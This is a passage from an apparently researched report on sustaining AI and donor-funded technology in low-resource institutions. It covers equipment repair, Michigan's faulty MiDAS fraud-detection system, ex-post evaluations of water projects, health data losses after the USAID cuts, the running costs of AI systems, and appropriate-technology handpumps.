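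| Rewrite a language model's instructions | Whoever built the application | Edit them if it has access, otherwise report the problem |
| Fix cameras, scanners and data feeds | The operator, with the manufacturer for special parts | Make simple repairs and train users |
| Retrain the model | The supplier | Collect examples of errors |
| Replace the system | The buyer, often a ministry or donor | Test alternatives, if it can export its data |
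| Switch the system off | The operator, unless a higher authority requires its use | Return to a manual procedure |

Changing a threshold takes seconds, but choosing the right one requires local data and someone who can interpret them. The teams in Manila and Vietnam had both, but a clinic without laboratory results would have to guess. A new threshold also cannot fix a model that has become worse at distinguishing sick people from healthy ones.

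Applications built on a language model usually include written instructions, for example about which national treatment guidelines to follow. If the health ministry changes its malaria guidelines, someone has to update these instructions. This takes medical knowledge more than programming skill, so a clinic's own staff might do it well, but a clinic that received a finished product may not be able to read the instructions. Whoever edits them should rerun a fixed set of test cases afterwards, since a change that improves the answers on malaria could make those on pneumonia worse. Other faults are in the software around the model, such as the slow replies and poorly visible alerts at Penda's clinics in Nairobi, which benefited from having engineers who could work on them.

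Local staff are more likely to be able to repair cameras, scanners and other equipment than any other part of an AI system, and there is plenty of evidence on how often such equipment is out of order. Hospital inventories from 1986 to 2010, covering about 112,000 pieces of medical equipment, listed about 38% of those in developing countries as out of service. X-ray machines had the highest rate, at 47%. Many commonly quoted figures are higher. *The availability and functionality of medical equipment*, a study of Ethiopian hospitals, cites a World Health Organization estimate of 50% to 80%. However, hospitals compiled the inventories themselves and may have left out broken machines in storerooms, which would make the inventory figures too low.

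Much of this equipment needs only a simple repair. Between 2003 and 2008, volunteer engineers and students tried to fix 2,529 broken items in 60 poorly equipped hospitals in 11 countries. They had a basic toolkit, a small budget for local parts and experts to contact for advice. They got 72% of the items back into use without importing any parts. In a quarter of the repairs that they documented well, the machine only needed installing or its users needed training. Two-thirds of these repairs required only basic skills from a list of 107, each of which an instructor could teach in an hour or two.

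Hospital staff tend to give a different explanation for broken equipment. *Strengthening biomedical engineering systems in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that in 2023 persistent shortages of spare parts were the main barrier to repairs in 69% of the hospitals it covered in Kenya, 71% in Tanzania, 78% in Malawi and all seven in Nigeria. Both findings could be right. Most of the hospitals the volunteers visited had at most one technical employee, so easy repairs had piled up. Where technicians have already done the easy repairs, the machines still broken are more likely to need parts.

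Institutions that lack technicians also tend to lack spare parts. *Effect of deploying biomedical equipment technician on the functionality of medical equipment* compared 11 government hospitals in rural Nepal that had a trained equipment technician with 11 that did not. Ten of the hospitals without a technician had no spare parts, compared with four of the hospitals with a technician. This may be because technicians order parts and look after them, or because better-run hospitals are more likely to have both.

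Training a few local technicians could prevent some AI failures, such as those that start with a dirty lens or a badly positioned patient. It would help less with faults in the model itself, because a technician can replace a blown fuse with a similar one from the market but cannot find a local substitute for the supplier's training code.

Jacaranda could retrain the model behind its text-message service because it had built the service and employed a technical team. Most operators can only send the supplier examples of errors and ask for a new version. Unless the contract sets a deadline, the supplier decides when to respond, and it may have little reason to hurry over a fault that affects a few rural clinics. Operators can download an open-weight model and legally modify it themselves, but most would still lack the skills. A retrained model needs the same checks as a new one.

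Replacing the system lets the operator end a bad relationship with a supplier, but it is slow. The same score may mean something different in the new product, as the South African comparison of tuberculosis software showed, so staff need a new threshold and baseline. They also need their old records in a form the new system can read.

### Switching the system off

An operator waiting for a repair can stop using the system. That requires someone with the authority to stop it, a manual procedure to replace it, and staff who still know how to follow that procedure.

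If a ministry or donor chose the system, it can be unclear who has the authority to suspend it. The district officer who could do so may not want to explain the decision to the ministry. This is another reason to agree in advance on who decides to suspend the system and at what level of accuracy.

The manual procedure can require more resources or miss cases. The clinic in the earlier example screens 300 people a month for tuberculosis and sends the 35 whom the software flags for a laboratory test. Without the software, it could test everyone, but that would take more than eight times as many tests. It could ask a radiologist to read the images, if it could find one, or test only people with symptoms and miss those who have tuberculosis without symptoms.

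A faulty system may therefore be better than the manual procedure. Suppose the software's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, and the manual procedure would find 60% of cases. Among 100 people with the disease, staff would miss 20 if they kept the software and 40 if they switched it off. They should keep using it while they wait for a repair, and perhaps lower the threshold in the meantime. But to make this comparison, staff need to know how well the manual procedure works, and few clinics are likely to have measured that since they adopted the software.

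Staff can also lose the skill to work without the software. Experienced employees leave, and their successors may never have done the job by hand. Working manually one day a month could keep staff in practice. If the software ran in the background that day without affecting decisions, the clinic could also check its scores.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Correcting a system's past errors can take far longer than repairing it or switching it off, as the US state of Michigan found with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the $47 million system in October 2013 to process claims and detect fraud. The known faults were in its programmed rules and data handling, not in a trained model, but finding and reversing wrong decisions would take similar work in either case.

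Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was under financial pressure. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). In 2012 the state announced that it would lay off up to 404 of the agency's roughly 1,200 workers (Associated Press, *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off*, 2012).

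People disagree about whether the system caused the layoffs. The state blamed a fall in federal funding, which resulted from the number of cases halving since 2009. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) supports this account and describes similar cuts in other states where nobody mentioned a new computer system. But Kohl, a law professor who has represented accused claimants, writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the state laid off many staff in favour of computerised processes. Whatever the reason, the layoffs left the agency with far fewer people to catch the system's errors. The deployment itself then weakened oversight further, because the agency let MiDAS decide tens of thousands of fraud cases with no human review. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) see a similar combination of mass layoffs and rapid AI deployment in the US federal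 government's more recent Department of Government Efficiency.

One MiDAS rule took the wages that employers reported for each quarter and spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. According to a lawsuit that Bridge Magazine describes, an electrician named Kevin Grifka earned $9,407 in the early part of a quarter and nothing after his employer laid him off. Under the rule, he appeared to have earned about $724 every week, including the weeks for which he had correctly claimed benefits. The agency accused him of fraud and demanded nearly $13,000. He went to its office three times with pay stubs and his layoff notice, without success.

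In other cases MiDAS lacked information that claimants had already provided. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, found signs that the agency had lost or corrupted records when it moved them from its 30-year-old mainframe. MiDAS also could not read documents that staff had scanned into a separate system, so a claimant could fax in an answer and still be accused because MiDAS had no record of it.

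The penalties made these errors costly. Someone who had received $10,000 in benefits could have to repay it all, plus a $40,000 penalty and interest. The agency collected by taking part of people's wages and their tax refunds. Some learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money, because it had posted the notice to an online account they no longer used or sent it to an old address.

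The number of fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014, more than double the highest figure of the previous five years. A simple control chart would have shown this. But an agency under pressure to find fraud could take such a rise as a sign of success, and its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. Checking a few cases by hand would have been more informative. The agency later reversed 85% of the fully automated findings, so a manager who had picked ten at random would probably have found eight or nine that the later review would reverse. (The manager might have let some of them stand, because the US Department of Labor disallowed the spreading of wages only afterwards.)

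MiDAS's errors went unnoticed for seven months at most. On 29 April 2014 an administrative law judge threw out a fraud finding and blamed a glitch in the new system, and the agency's representative conceded that the claimant had done nothing wrong. Other judges reached similar conclusions that summer. Some agency employees told Steve Gray, a law professor at the University of Michigan, that the computer was making bad decisions but that they could not get anyone at the agency to act. The agency stopped the automatic decisions only in August 2015, more than 15 months after the April ruling. According to Kohl, the company that built MiDAS said the state asked about turning it off only after newspapers had made it a big issue. Most of the delay therefore came after people at the agency had reason to know about the errors, and better monitoring alone might not have shortened it much.

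The agency kept MiDAS but required trained staff to make every fraud decision. Kohl told Michigan Public (2020) that this had reduced wrongful accusations dramatically. The US Department of Labor now tells all states to have a person review such decisions. However, Michigan's own figures show that human involvement is not enough. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports a review of 62,784 cases from the 22 months of automatic decisions. MiDAS had decided 40,195 of them alone. It had flagged the other 22,589 and passed them to investigators, and the agency reversed 44% of those on review.

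The errors in this second group came mainly from the rule on wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 of these cases and attributes 72% of the reversals to averaging wages over a quarter. An investigator who applied the same rule as the computer would have made the same mistake. In another 15% of the reversals, staff reached the claimant and got information they had lacked.

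The two sets of cases together imply about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the total. The better-known figure of 93% comes from the first 22,427 automated cases the agency reviewed (Associated Press, 2017), and some later accounts wrongly apply it to all the fraud findings. The agency also said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. If so, many of them had faced a penalty of four times the overpayment for an honest mistake.

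The review took until August 2017, two years after the automatic decisions stopped. The agency could carry it out because it could list every case in which it had alleged fraud, but it could not always reconstruct why it had done so. Some old records no longer existed, and employers often failed to provide weekly wages. In cases that depended on averaged wages, the agency reversed the finding unless the employer supplied the weekly figures. Under the opposite rule, fraud findings would have stood whenever the evidence was missing.

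Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In many cases it had nothing to refund because it had never collected the penalty. For people who had paid, the delay in getting their money back could be as harmful as the amount taken. Grant Bauserman had been entitled to all his benefits, but in December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910 (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022). He protested on time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June, before it had properly considered his evidence. It cancelled the finding in September 2015, almost ten months after the accusation, and later returned his money.

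Refunds did not make up for lost homes or damaged credit ratings. In 2015, Bauserman and others sued for their further losses, and the state fought the case for years. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that people could claim damages from the state for this kind of constitutional violation. In January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS went into use, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

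By then the agency had decided to replace MiDAS. Dale (2023), the agency's director, wrote that the new $78 million system would give the agency easier access to its own data and let it make changes more quickly. An operator needs both to investigate and repair a system itself, and Michigan was paying for them a decade after it bought MiDAS.

Some people may never have their cases corrected. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, even if the notice had gone to an old address. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency still treated incorrect findings as final when people had missed the deadline, and that it was still taking money from the wages of some of these people. She does not say how many people this affected. The agency's review was supposed to cover cases that nobody had appealed.

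## What survives after the donor or supplier leaves

Michigan could pay for its own review and a replacement system. Institutions that receive technology through aid often also rely on the donor for staff, internet connections and spare parts, and can lose all of these when the project ends. Donors seldom go back to find out what happened.

### How donors check on finished projects

An ex-post evaluation studies a project's results years after the project closed. Evaluators return to the sites, see what still works, interview the people who run it and compare what they find with the project's records.

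Most evaluations happen much earlier. The European Court of Auditors, in *European Union development assistance for drinking water supply and basic sanitation* (2012), notes that the European Commission normally starts its final evaluation just before or just after a project ends. The equipment is new then, and evaluators can only predict whether the benefits will last. Some agencies routinely go back, such as JICA, Japan's aid agency, which generally evaluates projects again within three years of their completion.

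Donors later checked for lasting benefits in only 23 of 114 education projects in Indonesia, and found them in 12, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Were donors serious about the sustainability of benefits from projects?* (2025). Donors' own reports had rated 82% of the 114 projects as successful and judged 59% likely to have lasting benefits. Even if donors had picked the 23 at random, the share of all the projects with lasting benefits could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%, and they may well have preferred to revisit projects they expected to have gone well.

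Many ex-post evaluations also lack a baseline. If nobody recorded how many pumps worked when a project closed, a later evaluator cannot tell whether the number has fallen since. Without a comparison group of similar places that had no project, the evaluator cannot tell how much of what remains is due to the project.

### Six American water projects

USAID, the American aid agency, commissioned six ex-post evaluations between 2016 and 2019, after news reports of broken water systems in countries where it had long invested. Its *What Does It Take to Sustain Water, Sanitation, and Hygiene Outcomes?* summarises them. The evaluators chose from projects that had closed three to ten years earlier, and preferred those with good records from the time of closure. Even so, only the Madagascar project had fully comparable data, and none of the evaluations had a comparison group.

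Three evaluations covered rural water points that village committees managed.

| Country | Years since closure | Water points still working | Payment for water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethiopia | 8 | 44% | 6 of 12 committees collected any fees |
| Senegal | 4 | 63% | 33% of users said they paid |
| Mozambique | 4 | 65% | 60% of households said they paid |

If every water point worked at closure and a constant share of the survivors failed each year, the annual loss was about 10% in Ethiopia and Mozambique and 11% in Senegal. On those assumptions, Ethiopia's result looks much worse than the others because its water points had twice as long to fail. The samples were small, with 46 water points in Mozambique and 54 in Ethiopia, and the Ethiopian ones were all in one zone.

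Monitoring had lasted no better than the pumps. All three governments had policies on testing rural water, but the evaluators found no regular testing in any of the countries. Most water points had been tested when the project built them and seldom or never since. No national or regional office could supply information on the condition of water points. Some Ethiopian districts had lists, but these were out of date, and the evaluators often had to ask local officials where the pumps were. Ethiopian officials and committees also disagreed about who was responsible for major repairs.

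The projects had tried to prepare for repairs. In Senegal, the project trained repair companies and arranged contracts between them and the water committees. Four years later, none of the contracts were still in place, partly because some committees had not paid, though some companies still did occasional jobs. In Mozambique, the project helped set up businesses to sell spare parts, but these had closed, possibly because they had too few customers. Committees also lost skills when trained members left. The evaluators concluded that lack of money was a bigger obstacle than lack of parts.

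In Madagascar, the evaluators found that the share of people using a latrine fell from 69% to 45% in three years, and the share of households with a place to wash their hands with soap and water fell from 8% to 2%. The country's water systems may have done better. A separate study by Villanova University found that all ten privately managed systems it examined still worked, though some had poor water quality and too few customers to be secure.

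The two urban projects had more lasting results. In Indonesia, USAID had helped water companies improve their management. Seven years after the project closed, six of the eight companies studied had extended their coverage, and average coverage had risen from 35% to 43% of the population in five years. Their water quality monitoring had also improved, according to an index that included how often they took samples and how they responded to bad results. But their finances had weakened substantially, and customers of all eight complained about interruptions or poor water.

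The operating manuals that the project left behind can hardly explain why seven of the eight companies had improved their management, though USAID's report gives the manuals much of the credit. DAI (2018), the contractor that ran the project, reports that only three of the eight still used the manual regularly. The manuals may have helped those three.

In India, the project had worked with national, state and city governments for 17 years. The national government built the project's accounting reforms into its own funding programmes, and most of the cities the evaluators visited still used them. Officials in Bangalore said electronic management tools had helped cut the share of water lost or unbilled from 51% to 27%. But none of the project's training networks was still active, and cities had not updated the slum maps the project had helped them make.

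USAID concluded that its help lasted where it had worked with committed governments and utilities, often in places that already had more capacity. This does not show that the help caused the success. Suppose 80% of strong institutions and 40% of weak ones would keep a system running without training. If a donor trained them all and the training had no effect, it would still seem to have worked at 80% of the strong institutions and only 40% of the weak ones. The urban utilities also had paid staff and regular customers, while the rural committees depended on volunteers. And the evaluators judged villages by whether a pump worked, but utilities mainly by their coverage and management.

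AI pilots have the same problem. A ministry that tests software in its best-run hospitals may learn that the software can work, but it learns little about whether it would work in a remote clinic with two nurses. The Indonesian and Indian results still suggest that existing capacity helps predict where a system will last, even if nobody knows how much capacity a donor can add.

Other kinds of aid have had more lasting results. Plan International USA's *USAID's ex-post evaluations identified programs that really worked* describes evaluations of 12 food programmes in four countries, which found that many results had lasted or improved two to three years after the programmes closed. The evaluators went back sooner than in most of the water studies, and Plan runs aid programmes itself, so it has an interest in the subject.

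### Working equipment and untested water

In 2011, the European Court of Auditors examined 23 water and sanitation projects in six African countries. The projects had cost more than €400 million, and the EU had paid about half. Three were still under way and many of the others had closed only a year or two earlier, so the auditors saw most of the equipment while it was still fairly new.

In the 18 projects with information on the condition of the water supply equipment, it was in good order in ten, had minor weaknesses in seven, and had serious problems in one. But only two of 23 projects clearly met their users' needs, and another six met them with minor weaknesses.

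A programme in 24 small Nigerian towns shows how both findings can be true. Its pumps were in good condition, but the designers had expected them to run on grid electricity, which was almost non-existent. The towns had standby generators but could not afford enough diesel to run them regularly, so the pumps stood idle most of the time and people kept using their old water sources.

Almost all the projects were short of money. Water fees covered running costs in only four of the 23. In the suburbs of Luanda, Angola's capital, the water company billed customers for less than half of the water it produced and collected about half of what it billed, so people paid for less than a quarter of the water. In the three projects where partner governments had made formal commitments, they broke them.

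With two exceptions, the organisations running the systems did not regularly check that the water was safe to drink. In the Angolan city of Tombwa, the operator told the auditors that it analysed the water every day but gave them no records. In Njombe, a rural district of Tanzania, a local laboratory tested the water irregularly. Farmers then began using fertilisers and pesticides near the source. The laboratory was not equipped to detect these, so samples had to go to the capital, which cost more and took a long time.

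Njombe's problem could also arise with AI. An operator that keeps testing for familiar errors may miss a new kind, just as the laboratory's usual tests could not detect pesticides. For example, a hospital might check every month that its X-ray software still detects tuberculosis in adults, but not notice that staff have started using it on children.

The European Commission replied that it accepts a new water system only if the water meets minimum standards. This check cannot detect a problem that starts later, and neither can a test of an AI model's accuracy before purchase. The Commission also said that most of the projects had several aims and met at least one, and it warned against generalizing from 23 varied projects. Its point about aims is reasonable, since a project could fall short of an ambitious plan and still give people more water than before.

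Eight of the projects had no clearly defined objectives, and another ten lacked clear indicators, baselines or targets, so nobody could have settled the matter for them by measurement. A clinic that receives software with no agreed minimum accuracy has a similar problem. The Commission could have monitored 20 of the projects after they ended, but did so for only two.

One of the more successful projects was in Jigawa, a state in northern Nigeria. Associations of water users ran simple systems in 12 small towns, and a state agency helped them with maintenance and repairs. By the time of the audit, more than 100 other towns had copied the approach.

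### Digital projects before AI

Government computer projects in poorer countries had a bad record long before AI. In 2003 Richard Heeks, a researcher at the University of Manchester, estimated that 35% were total failures, which governments never put into use or abandoned immediately. Another 50% were partial failures, which missed major goals or had serious unwanted effects, and only 15% were successes. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) quotes these figures. They are one researcher's estimates and are more than 20 years old, and some of the partial failures may have been useful systems.

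In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, Heeks blames failure on gaps between a project's design and the conditions in which people have to use it. The Nigerian water pumps that needed a reliable electricity grid would be an example. A summary of his work by The Communication Initiative also describes "sustainability failures", in which a project starts successfully and collapses after a year or two. The East African pilots of tuberculosis software that shut down when donors stopped paying for subscriptions were failures of this kind.

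Projects also fail in rich countries, and whether a project counts as a failure can depend on when someone judges it. The University of Manchester's *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales* calls the British health service's £12.4 billion IT programme a partial failure, but adds that people might consider it a success three, five or ten years later.

### Health data after USAID

In January 2025 the US government froze foreign aid and then closed USAID. Projects that would have ended at different times over several years lost funding almost at once. The cuts revealed which parts of many countries' health systems had depended on American money, including some that governments appeared to control.

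Kenya's health ministry managed the country's electronic medical records, but a USAID-funded organisation owned the server. When the funding stopped, the records became inaccessible and clinics went back to paper registers, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Data crisis following USAID's withdrawal*. In Nigeria's Kebbi state, a consulting firm managed data on HIV patients and drug supplies with its own trained staff. EngenderHealth's *We Lost Access to Our Own Data* reports that when the project stopped, the state did not receive the firm's laptops, login details or data.

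*A Year After USAID* (Powell and Badiee, 2026) describes the loss of access in Kenya and a similar loss in Zambia as temporary. Kenya has since moved to take control of several health platforms that USAID had helped build and host, according to allAfrica's *Kenya to Repatriate Health Data After Trump-Era USAID Cuts*. An operator that uses a hosted language model has the same weakness as the Kenyan ministry, because another organisation can switch off the server.

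Systems that ministries owned seem to have held up better than those donors ran separately. Health ministries in 75 countries use DHIS2, free software from the University of Oslo, to collect statistics from clinics at national scale. The developers' *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025) reports that all the national systems were still online in April 2025, while donors' separate systems had closed in many places. The developers based this on an informal survey of their own partners, and they had an interest in promoting DHIS2. allAfrica reports that access to Kenya's national health information system was also disrupted. The developers also acknowledge that some countries lost core technical teams because American agencies had paid the whole team.

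Even if local ownership explains much of the difference, AI systems may be harder to keep running than DHIS2. Collecting monthly totals from clinics takes less equipment and support than running software that staff use with every patient.

The World Health Organization's *The impact of suspensions and reductions in health official development assistance* (2025) reports on a survey of WHO's own country offices. Of the 65 offices that answered, 45% reported disruption to health management information systems and 32% to electronic health records. Only 12% of the offices that answered a question about how their country was responding said it was taking over systems donors had supported. These were officials' impressions from March and early April, and some governments may have taken over systems later.

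The cuts also made it harder to find out what was happening to patients. *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports from 31,628 sites in PEPFAR, the American HIV programme. During 2025, 3.9% of the sites stopped reporting, and the researchers could not determine what happened to the 441,822 people those sites had been treating. Some may have continued treatment at the same clinic or moved to another one. PEPFAR's data also do not distinguish a clinic that tested nobody from one that sent no figures.

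At the sites that reported throughout, the number of people on treatment rose by 0.3%, while HIV tests fell by 6% and new diagnoses by 13%. The programme would have looked stable to someone who checked only the treatment figures. Honermann and colleagues warn that these figures respond late, partly because half the patients had received six months of medicine at their last visit. PEPFAR also lost 16% of its technical, professional and data staff.

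After the United States cut foreign aid, some health facilities in Zambia lost resources that an AI system would need. For *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions* (2026), Tantum, Anderson and colleagues visited 34 facilities in April and May 2025, and 24 reported changes that they linked to the cuts. Some had lost internet connections that USAID had paid for, which made electronic records harder to use. Some were short of tests for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, and some had lost staff. The study relied on health workers' accounts and had no measurements from before the cuts, so some of these problems may have had other causes.

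Zambia's system for carrying samples to laboratories also collapsed. According to *Impacts of US Bilateral Aid Disruptions on HIV Resurgence in Zambia*, PEPFAR had paid for four-fifths of it, including fuel and laboratory workers. Orders for test materials stopped shortly before delivery. If a clinic that uses X-ray software loses its laboratory service, it can no longer confirm a diagnosis or check the software's scores.

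National surveys could give a less direct check, for example by showing that a disease is much more common than clinics' records suggest. USAID was also the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys, which *When health data go dark* calls the most reliable source of health data for many countries. Work on the surveys stopped almost everywhere in early 2025. Powell and Badiee report that philanthropic donors have since paid to finish the surveys in progress and to keep the programme going for up to three more years.

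### What an AI system costs every year

A donor can buy a computer once, but somebody has to keep paying for most of what an AI system needs. The table lists the main costs, how each price is likely to change, and what happens if nobody pays.

| Yearly cost | Likely direction | If nobody pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model use or licence | Falling fast for language models, less predictable for specialised medical software | The system stops, and everyone notices |
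| Internet and electricity | Varies by place, and can rise with fuel prices | The service slows down or stops |
| Devices and their replacement | Falling slowly | Some devices break, and others give worse images or readings |
| Staff and training | Usually rising with wages | Remaining staff do the urgent work and drop the checks |
| Reference tests | Fairly stable, since they need physical supplies and laboratory time | The system looks the same |
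| Audits | Mostly skilled labour, though AI may do part of the work | The system looks the same |

An operator that runs the software itself must also pay for security and hosting. According to DHIS2, prolonged funding shortages can prevent operators from installing security updates.

An operator short of money has a reason to cut reference tests and audits first, because cutting them brings no immediate complaints, whereas staff would notice at once if it stopped paying for the model. A tight budget can therefore leave a system unmonitored without anyone deciding to accept lower quality.

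The fall in the price of language models helps less than it may seem, because the model is only part of the running cost. The clinic in the earlier example screens 300 people a month and gives a random 30 of them a reference test. Suppose, using invented prices, that each screening costs $0.50 in model charges, each test costs $10, staff time costs $2,600 a year, and connections and devices cost $2,000 a year. The clinic then pays $1,800 a year for the model and $3,600 for the tests, which brings the total to $10,000 a year before any audit. If the model charge fell by 90%, the clinic would save $1,620 and still need $8,380 a year.

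An operator may also have to switch to a newer model to benefit from lower prices, and it should test that model before relying on it. Testing need not be expensive if the operator has kept a set of past cases with known answers. A clinic without such a set would need new reference tests, which could cost more than the switch saves. Spending on models could also rise even as prices fall if staff use them for more tasks or choose the most capable ones.

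Several current AI programmes will last two to four years, and some of the support comes as credits for using a company's models. In the example, credits would at first cover 18% of the clinic's costs. If the price fell by 90% before the credits ran out, replacing them would cost the clinic only $180 a year. The end of free access may therefore be less of a threat than Galdon Clavell and Magaard fear, provided that the supplier passes on lower costs or the clinic can change suppliers.

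The other $8,200 would be harder to replace. If a grant had paid for the staff and tests as well, the ministry would have to take over all of these costs at once. If not, the clinic may never have had proper monitoring. In 11 of the 23 projects that the European Court of Auditors examined, the planning documents did not show how anyone would pay for maintenance and replacement. An AI project that budgets only for credits, devices and initial training would also have no plan to pay for them.

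AI could reduce some of the other costs, for instance by rating patient records in an audit, as language models did in the Nairobi study. It would help less with laboratory tests, because somebody still has to buy the cartridges and transport the samples.

### The sensors that Rwanda did not take over

Monitoring equipment also has to be handed over. The sensors in the Rwandan handpump study came from Portland State University in the United States, which received a grant of just under £200,000 in December 2013 to test them. The university hoped that the Rwandan government would eventually take ownership of the sensors and pay a fee for the data. GSMA's *Case Study 6* reports that the government was enthusiastic but short of funds, and had not taken them over.

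GSMA, the mobile phone industry association that awarded the grant, says the service with sensors cost roughly the same per working pump as repairs on request. It divided the total cost of the pumps and their maintenance by the share of time they worked, which was 91% with sensors and a dedicated team and 68% with repairs on request. If the two results were equal, the service with sensors cost about a third more per installed pump (91 ÷ 68 ≈ 1.34).

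Villagers got more water and spent less time without a pump, so the service may well have been worth the extra money. But the government would have had to find that money in its budget, while the benefits went to the villagers. A ministry could face the same difficulty in monitoring an AI system, because monitoring may lower the cost of each correct diagnosis and still raise the total bill.

The sensors also needed maintenance. The first version had problems with battery life, weak signals and water leaks, and the university redesigned the sensor to fit on the outside of the pump. A government that took over the sensors would have needed technicians and spare parts for them as well as for the pumps.

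The charity Living Water International paid to continue the service with the dedicated team. By March 2016 it had the redesigned sensors on a few of its pumps in Rwanda. The university began selling monitoring as a service and won contracts worth more than $2 million from charities and international donors.

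## Choosing technology the institution can keep running

The Rwandan government never found the money for the handpump sensors. A donor can try to avoid this by choosing equipment that costs little to run and that local people can repair. This idea is part of an approach to aid called appropriate technology, which development workers have argued about for half a century.

In *Small is Beautiful*, the economist E. F. Schumacher (1973) classified technologies by the cost of equipping one worker. Using symbolic figures, he called the traditional tools of a poor country a "$1 technology" and the factories of a rich one a "$1,000 technology", and proposed a "$100 technology" in between. His main concern was jobs. Someone who saves a month's pay every year can afford equipment that costs a year's income after 12 years, but if it costs ten years' income, saving takes 120 years, so the technology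 cannot spread without outside money. He also thought simple equipment would be easier to maintain and repair on the spot, and that its users would need less training and supervision.

He called this intermediate technology. *Appropriate Technology for Socioeconomic Development in Third World Countries* reports that some people thought the name suggested something second-rate, and that "appropriate technology" became the more common term after a 1968 conference in Oxford. This term also covers whether equipment suits local customs and institutions, so a large or complicated machine can be appropriate in the right place.

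### Pumps that villagers could repair

India had a three-level system for maintaining handpumps. Villagers did the basic upkeep, local mechanics did harder repairs, and mobile government teams, each responsible for 500 pumps, dealt with complex faults below ground. *VLOM for Rural Water Supply* (Colin, 1999) reports that the teams could not keep up as the number of pumps grew, and breakdowns came to last 45 days on average.

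From 1981 to 1991 a World Bank and United Nations project tested 40 types of handpump in laboratories and monitored 2,700 pumps in use, according to Akvopedia, an online encyclopedia on water. The project team concluded that centralised maintenance caused many of the problems, but that villages could take over maintenance only if the pump's design allowed it. Their standard, called village-level operation and maintenance (VLOM), required a pump that a village caretaker with few skills and tools could maintain. The pump also had to be robust and cost-effective, and it had to be made in the country where it was used, mainly so that spare parts would be available.

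The piston of a deep-well pump sits far underground at the end of a long pipe. Loughborough University's *VLOM pumps* describes newer designs in which the pipe is at least as wide as the cylinder that holds the piston, so a mechanic can pull up the piston without removing the pipe. Some pumps also have rods that people can take apart without tools. The best-known VLOM pump, the Afridev, went into limited production in Kenya in 1985.

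Many VLOM pumps broke down anyway. In Ethiopia, the Afridev's rod connectors wore holes in its plastic pipes, and a caretaker could not replace the damaged sections alone. Some rods came apart after a few months, and retrieving them took a special tool. By the time these faults were found, most of the money for improving the design had run out. By the early 1990s, pumps throughout the developing world had fallen into disrepair, including some VLOM models. In Cameroon, council records collected between 2010 and 2022 show that one in three handpumps of all kinds was out of order. RWSN's *Functionality of water supply handpumps in Cameroon (Central Africa)* attributes some of the early failures to poor components and rapid corrosion.

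Some pumps that did not meet the standard worked well. A project in Guinea-Bissau got 90% of the handpumps in one region working, although three-quarters of them were not VLOM designs. Government teams, with outside support, trained local mechanics who charged villages for repairs. Colin concludes that the maintenance system may matter at least as much as the pump. Parry-Jones, Reed and Skinner (2001), in *Sustainable Handpump Projects in Africa*, cite a specialist on Zimbabwe who went further and said that only the system mattered. That seems too strong, because one supposedly VLOM pump in Guinea-Bissau, the WAVIN, failed so often that people in one area stopped repairing it even when the parts were free.

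VLOM pumps worked best in villages that received long-term support. In Karonga, Malawi, project staff spent four years helping villages after installing Afridevs. Two years after the support ended, 95% of the pumps were working, and villagers had replaced rods and even sections of pipe themselves. But half the pumps had only one trained attendant or none, most villages lacked at least one of the four essential tools, and village shops had stopped selling spare parts because too few people bought them. A survey a few years later might have found fewer working pumps. Colin found little evidence that governments could provide this kind of support on their own.

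### The Bush Pump and the PlayPump

Zimbabwe's national handpump is the Bush Pump. The Zimbabwe Government's *Bush Pump Zimbabwe Standard Specification* traces it to 1933, when Tommy Murgatroyd, who worked on water supply in Matabeleland, designed the first version. Zimbabwean companies make the whole pump. Its most distinctive part is a hardwood block that serves as both bearing and lever mechanism, as the Rural Water Supply Network's *Bush pump* explains.

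In *The Zimbabwe Bush Pump*, de Laet and Mol (2000) attribute the pump's success to what they call fluidity. They argue that its boundaries, what counts as working order and even the identity of its maker are flexible, and that in remote places an adaptable object may be stronger than a rigid one.

Yet the Bush Pump is not especially easy for villagers to maintain. According to Akvopedia's *Bush pump*, mechanics need lifting tackle but no special tools, and installation takes well-trained area mechanics. The pump also corrodes in acidic water. Parry-Jones and colleagues report that Zimbabwe's tiered repair system was slow because news of a breakdown had to pass through several levels. The pump's clearest advantage is that Zimbabwe does not depend on a foreign company for parts.

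The PlayPump, a South African invention, replaces the handle of a hand pump with a children's merry-go-round, which pumps water into a 2,500-litre tank on a tower. The company behind it planned to pay for maintenance by selling advertising space on the tank. In 2006 the American government and two foundations announced $16.4 million for PlayPumps, and the charity promoting them aimed to install 4,000 in ten African countries by 2010.

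UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007) found that the machine was robust and broke down less often than common handpumps. But it cost about $14,000, enough for several boreholes with ordinary pumps. When no children were around, adults had to push the merry-go-round that drives the pump, and all the women interviewed in Zambia disliked doing this. People in Mozambique said filling the tank took about four hours of continuous pumping, or roughly 625 litres an hour, which is less than half the advertised maximum.

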